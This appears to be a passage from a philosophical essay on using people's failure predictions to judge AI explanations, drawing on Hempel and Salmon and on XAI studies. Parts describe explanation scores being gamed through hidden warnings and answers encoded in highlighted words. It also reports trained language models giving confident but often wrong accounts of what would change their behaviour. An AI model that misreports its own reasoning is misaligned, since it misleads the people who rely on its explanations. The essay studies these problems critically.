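We could connect the best failure-predicting software that Chandrasekaran and colleagues trained to a red light that comes on whenever the software predicts a failure. Someone who followed the light would predict failures better than the workers who had practised with feedback. By the original argument, the light would be an excellent explanation, even though it explains nothing about the system.

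A list of the system's weak categories, such as a specification sheet with the entry "harsh lighting", is more like the sailors' knowledge of the tides. A defender of the criterion could answer that such lists do explain something. Salmon once held a view that supports this, the statistical relevance model described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*. A good list of weak categories does almost exactly what the model requires to explain a misclassified photograph, which is to divide photographs into groups with different failure rates, give the rate for each group, and say which group this photograph belongs to.

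However, different causal structures can produce the same statistics, and Salmon later gave up trying to define explanation in purely statistical terms. Suppose a security camera's software often fails at night. The cause may be the darkness itself or the grainy images from the camera's night mode. A list with the entry "photographs taken at night" predicts failures equally well in both cases, but a technician needs to know the cause to decide whether to install lamps or switch off the night mode.

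Practice with feedback can also improve predictions without any explanation. In Salmon's example, someone who has eaten several tasteless figs from one tree warns a friend that the next one will be tasteless too, without knowing any law about figs. Practice can also lead to real understanding, as when workers noticed that the visual question answering system usually answered "no" when asked about rain. In both cases the improvement comes from practice, so a control group with the same practice removes it from the explanation gain. A control group doesn't solve the problem of the light and the list, because only the explanation group sees them.

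One reply is to credit an explanation only for how much better people predict failures with it than with a matched warning, which carries the same information about failures but gives no reasons. An experimenter could train software to predict failures from the explanations, then show a second group a red light whenever it predicts one. But on ordinary items, the group shown the light may well do better than the group shown the explanations, because the software has already interpreted the explanations for them, just as software could use the Grad-CAM maps that did not detectably help people. If the experimenter subtracted the second group's score from the first's, even an excellent explanation might appear worthless.

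The benefit of understanding should appear when conditions change. Suppose the snow classifier fails on huskies only when there is snow, and that 90 of 100 ordinary husky photographs contain snow. The warning software has learned to flag every husky. A group of people has learned about the snow and applies the rule correctly nine times out of ten. The experimenter then replaces the snow with grass in 40 of the photographs:

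| | Ordinary photographs (90 with snow) | Edited photographs (50 with snow) |
|---|---|---|
| Light that flags every husky | 90% | 50% |
| People who know about the snow | 90% | 90% |

The explanation's gain over the warning is zero on the ordinary photographs and 40 points on the edited ones. A better warning light, one that flagged snow instead of huskies, would also pass this test, so the experimenter needs to test several kinds of change, including some that the warning's designers did not plan for. It also helps to show explanations and warnings only during practice and then test people without either, because a light that is switched off is little help with a new photograph unless people have worked out what triggers it.

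Together, these precautions deal with the warning light. They work less well against lists, because people can memorise a list and use it during the test. But a list has to become more and more specific to stay accurate after every change. People can learn most of what they need to know about why the classifier fails from an entry such as "dogs on snow, real or artificial, but not on white sand", so it matters less whether we call such a list an explanation.

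### Explanations that don't improve forecasts

Suppose a speech recogniser got a word wrong because a door slammed. This explanation may be entirely correct, but it helps people predict further errors only if they know when doors will slam. In a test with recordings of quiet rooms, it would not improve their predictions.

*Aspects of Scientific Explanation* discusses a similar case from the philosopher Michael Scriven. A bridge collapses, and investigators rule out an excessive load and external damage and find signs of metal fatigue. They can conclude that fatigue caused the collapse, but they know it was severe enough to do so only because the bridge fell. Hempel calls such explanations self-evidencing. He replies that somebody who had known how severe the fatigue was could have predicted the collapse. This defends his thesis about what an explanation implies in principle, but not the failure-prediction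 criterion, because participants in a test can use only what they know at the time.

Scriven's best-known example is paresis, a late form of syphilis that develops only when the disease is untreated. According to Salmon, about 25% of people with untreated latent syphilis develop it. Syphilis seems to explain why a patient has paresis, yet the best forecast for any one person with untreated syphilis is that they won't get it. Hempel denied that syphilis alone is an adequate explanation, since otherwise buying a ticket would explain why a man won the Irish sweepstakes.

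An explanation can show people when an AI system is likely to fail without making their predictions more accurate, but better scoring mostly solves this problem. Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 questions, including 100 that contain a date in an unusual format. It gets 25 of those 100 wrong and every other question right. Someone who learns that the format causes the errors should still predict a right answer every time, because the chatbot gets most of the unusual dates right too, so their accuracy stays at 97.5%. If they instead rate the risk of failure for each question, the area under the ROC curve rises from 0.5 to 0.96, because all the failures are among the 100 questions they rate as risky.

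Random failures are a harder case. Many chatbots choose their words partly at random. Suppose that, for this reason alone, one of them gives a wrong date in 3% of its answers, whatever the question. Someone who knows this knows exactly why the errors occur but can't predict which answers will be wrong. Salmon argued that when a process is truly random, we understand its improbable outcomes as well as its probable ones. On another view, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a statistical theory explains the probabilities and not the individual outcomes. On either view, the explanation can be good even if it doesn't help anyone tell failures from successes. It may still improve people's probability estimates if they had previously seen patterns that weren't there.

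Some explanations serve other purposes. A bank's software might reject a loan application because someone entered the applicant's income as $3,000 instead of $30,000. An explanation that reveals the error lets the applicant contest the decision, even if it teaches them nothing about the software's other mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues list "Why didn't it do z?" separately from questions about avoiding failures and link it to a different goal.

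These cases show that an explanation can be good without improving failure prediction. It seems right, then, to apply the criterion only to explanations meant to help people anticipate errors. This means that a low score doesn't count against an explanation written for an appeal or an accident report.

### Who predicts, and on which items

An explanation can help some predictors and mislead others. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations from two language models, before and after training, on five simulators ranging from the small Gemma-3-12B to the much stronger Opus 4.8. The original explanations didn't help the simulators predict the models' behaviour on altered inputs. After training, the explanations helped the weak simulators but made the strong ones less accurate. The trained models had learned to make confident, specific statements about what would change their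 behaviour, and these were often wrong.

These results contrast with those of Mayne and colleagues, whose simulators generally predicted better with explanations. *Would this change your answer?* suggests that the difference may come from the tasks. If so, a method's score depends on the tasks used as well as on who makes the predictions.

An evaluator can answer this objection by naming the users and the kind of items the score applies to. A drug trial also measures an effect in certain patients, and doctors still find the result meaningful even though other patients might respond differently. But an evaluator who gives this answer can't offer a single ranking of explanation methods for everyone or treat a machine's gain as a person's. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still uses the gain of a trained "agent model" to approximate how useful explanations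 are to people, although Poché and colleagues found that machine predictors can bypass explanations.

People may also predict failures from how hard an item seems to them, without thinking about the system. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching* states that, without explanations, people who do this should be better at predicting a classifier's correct answers than its mistakes. Someone who easily tells a Yorkshire terrier from a silky terrier will expect the classifier to do so too, while someone who knows less about dogs will be more likely to expect an error. Knowing the subject would then make people better at predicting the classifier's successes and worse at predicting its failures.

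*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) found in laboratory experiments that people expect tasks that are easy or hard for humans to be easy or hard for AI too, which distorts their beliefs about how well it performs. They treat a failure on a task that humans find easy as strong evidence of poor overall performance, although it need not be. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly reports that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

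People can sometimes predict an AI system's failures by intuition. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) notes that AI has trouble with poor lighting, motion blur and partly hidden objects, all of which people can recognise as difficult. Intuition can work even for stranger errors. In the first of eight experiments in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, 200 people saw 48 images that an algorithm had designed so that a classifier would mistake them for familiar objects, such as a bagel. For each image, they chose between the classifier's label and a label taken at random from the other images. Across the eight experiments, people could anticipate the classifier's answers without any explanation of how it worked.

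A control group removes much of this problem, because people without explanations can judge difficulty too. But if difficulty alone predicts the outcome correctly for 90% of the items, no explanation can add more than ten percentage points. A better test would address the objection by including enough items that people find easy but the system gets wrong, and enough that people find hard but the system gets right. A separate group could rate the items' difficulty beforehand, so that the experimenter can report the gain for each kind of item.

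### Rare and novel failures

A test can include only the failures that somebody has found or thought of. If a navigation app fails in a particular way once in 10,000 uses, a random sample of 300 uses has only a 3% chance of containing an example. But with a million uses a day, the app would fail this way about 100 times daily. Oversampling helps only with failure modes that the experimenter already knows about. If a type of failure doesn't occur in 300 random trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 1%.

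Hempel pointed out that even predictions in astronomy assume that nothing disturbs the system from outside. The laws of mechanics let us calculate the future position of Mars, as long as no unexpected comet hits it. Similarly, someone may understand a driving system perfectly and still not foresee an error caused by a new kind of road sign, because they don't know the sign exists.

Experimenters can partly answer this objection by keeping a whole failure mode out of the practice session and including it in the test. For example, people could learn about the snow classifier from photographs of dogs and then predict its answers for foxes on snow. Better predictions for the foxes would show that they had learned something more general than a list of bad cases. But experimenters have to know about a failure mode to include it, so no test can measure how well people would predict failures that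 nobody has imagined.

### Unfaithful explanations

An explanation can be wrong about the system and still lead to correct predictions. Suppose a classifier mistakes huskies for wolves when they are on snow, but people are told that the huskies' pale eyes cause the mistake. They would predict most of its errors correctly as long as most of the huskies were on snow, but they would still expect errors if the snow were replaced with grass. Tests on changed inputs can expose such explanations, but only if the experimenter happens to change a relevant feature.

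Hong and Roth describe how prediction tests can be seen as a special case of faithfulness tests, in which the predictor must be a person or a language model rather than any possible program. On this view, if an explanation improves predictions, that is some evidence that it is faithful. But the evidence is limited to the inputs tested and to what those predictors noticed.

Bove, Laugel and colleagues argue in *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) that developers should check whether an explanation is faithful before assessing anything else about it. They note that this check is technical and needs no users, and that an unfaithful explanation may lead people to reject a system or trust it without good reason. A separate faithfulness check would catch the story about pale eyes before anyone tested it on people.

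But there is no settled way to check faithfulness, and Bove and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still struggle to define and measure it. They also regard methods based on a fixed formula, such as Grad-CAM, as faithful by design. A formula guarantees that the software calculated what its designers intended, but the highlighted region may still not have caused the output. The maps that Adebayo and colleagues tested, for example, could highlight a text tag that the classifier ignored.

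Developers can manipulate some faithfulness scores. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) studied two widely used scores for explanations that highlight words. One measures how much a model's confidence falls when those words are deleted, and the other measures how well the words alone support the model's answer. The researchers greatly raised both scores without changing the model's predictions or explanations on ordinary test inputs. Their method works because texts with missing words look different from ordinary texts, so a model can treat the two differently. Checking faithfulness separately is still sound advice, but no single score can show that an explanation is faithful.

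### Optimising for the score

The title of that paper refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) describes how this could happen to a valid score for explanations. Researchers confirm that the score tracks quality in existing systems. Developers then build new systems to raise the score, and its validity can "wear off" because it may not track quality in those new systems.

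A developer who cared only about failure-prediction scores could train software to turn every explanation into a hidden warning. Ray and colleagues' fake attention map already works this way. Hsia and colleagues found a similar weakness in EVAL-X, a set of scores designed to resist such tricks. A simple method could raise the scores without limit by encoding the answer in the choice of highlighted words.

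*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses when optimising a measure does harm. It treats the measure M as the sum of the true goal G and a discrepancy ξ:

M = G + ξ

Here, M would be the failure-prediction score, G the understanding that an explanation gives, and ξ everything else that affects the score. If ξ follows a bell curve, Goodhart's law has only a very weak effect. But if extreme values of ξ are much more common than extreme values of G, then among the top scores, a higher score goes with less understanding.

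A prediction score can't exceed 100%, so the mathematical result for extreme values doesn't apply directly, but the same effect can still occur on a smaller scale. If honest explanations produce gains of up to ten points and hidden warnings produce gains of thirty, anyone who picks the method with the highest score will pick a hidden warning.

Optimising an explanation for a measure doesn't always spoil it. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) used a search algorithm to find the explanations that scored best on two faithfulness measures. These explanations also did well on three of four other measures, coming first on one of them, but random explanations did best on the fourth. All of these measures rest on the principle that changing important parts of the input should have a large effect on the output, so success on several of them is only weak evidence that explanations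 optimised for failure prediction would also help people understand the system.

Developers can also alter the gain by changing the system instead of the explanation. In *Self-CTRL* (2026), researchers trained a language model to behave more consistently with the rules it stated. The accuracy of a predictor that couldn't see the rules then rose from 73.0% to 78.5%. This reduced the measured benefit of the explanations, although a more predictable model is presumably better for users. A developer could also increase the gain by making a system erratic in a way that only its explanation reveals. If explanations raise people's accuracy from 60% to 80% with one system and from 90% to 95% with another, the first has the larger gain, but people are better off with the second. Evaluators should therefore report accuracy with and without the explanation, as well as the difference.

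The best protection against gaming is a final test that developers have not seen, with new participants, changed inputs and no explanations on the test items. It would detect a hidden warning that works only while people can see it. The test would soon stop being effective if developers could use its results to improve their next attempt, so evaluators would have to keep replacing it.

### A narrower claim

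The replies support a narrower conclusion than the original. An explanation meant to help certain people anticipate a system's errors is good for that purpose to the extent that it is faithful and improves their failure predictions more than a matched warning does, including on changed inputs. Unlike the original, this conclusion does not imply that a warning light is a good explanation or that a correct accident report is a bad one.

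Approving an explanation because it scores well on failure prediction is still risky, for two reasons. A high score doesn't cover failures that nobody thought to include in the test, and the explanation must also be faithful, which researchers don't yet know how to check reliably. These objections matter less when the score is low. If a large, well-designed test shows that an explanation doesn't help its intended users predict even the system's known failures, the explanation has not served its purpose, whatever its other merits.
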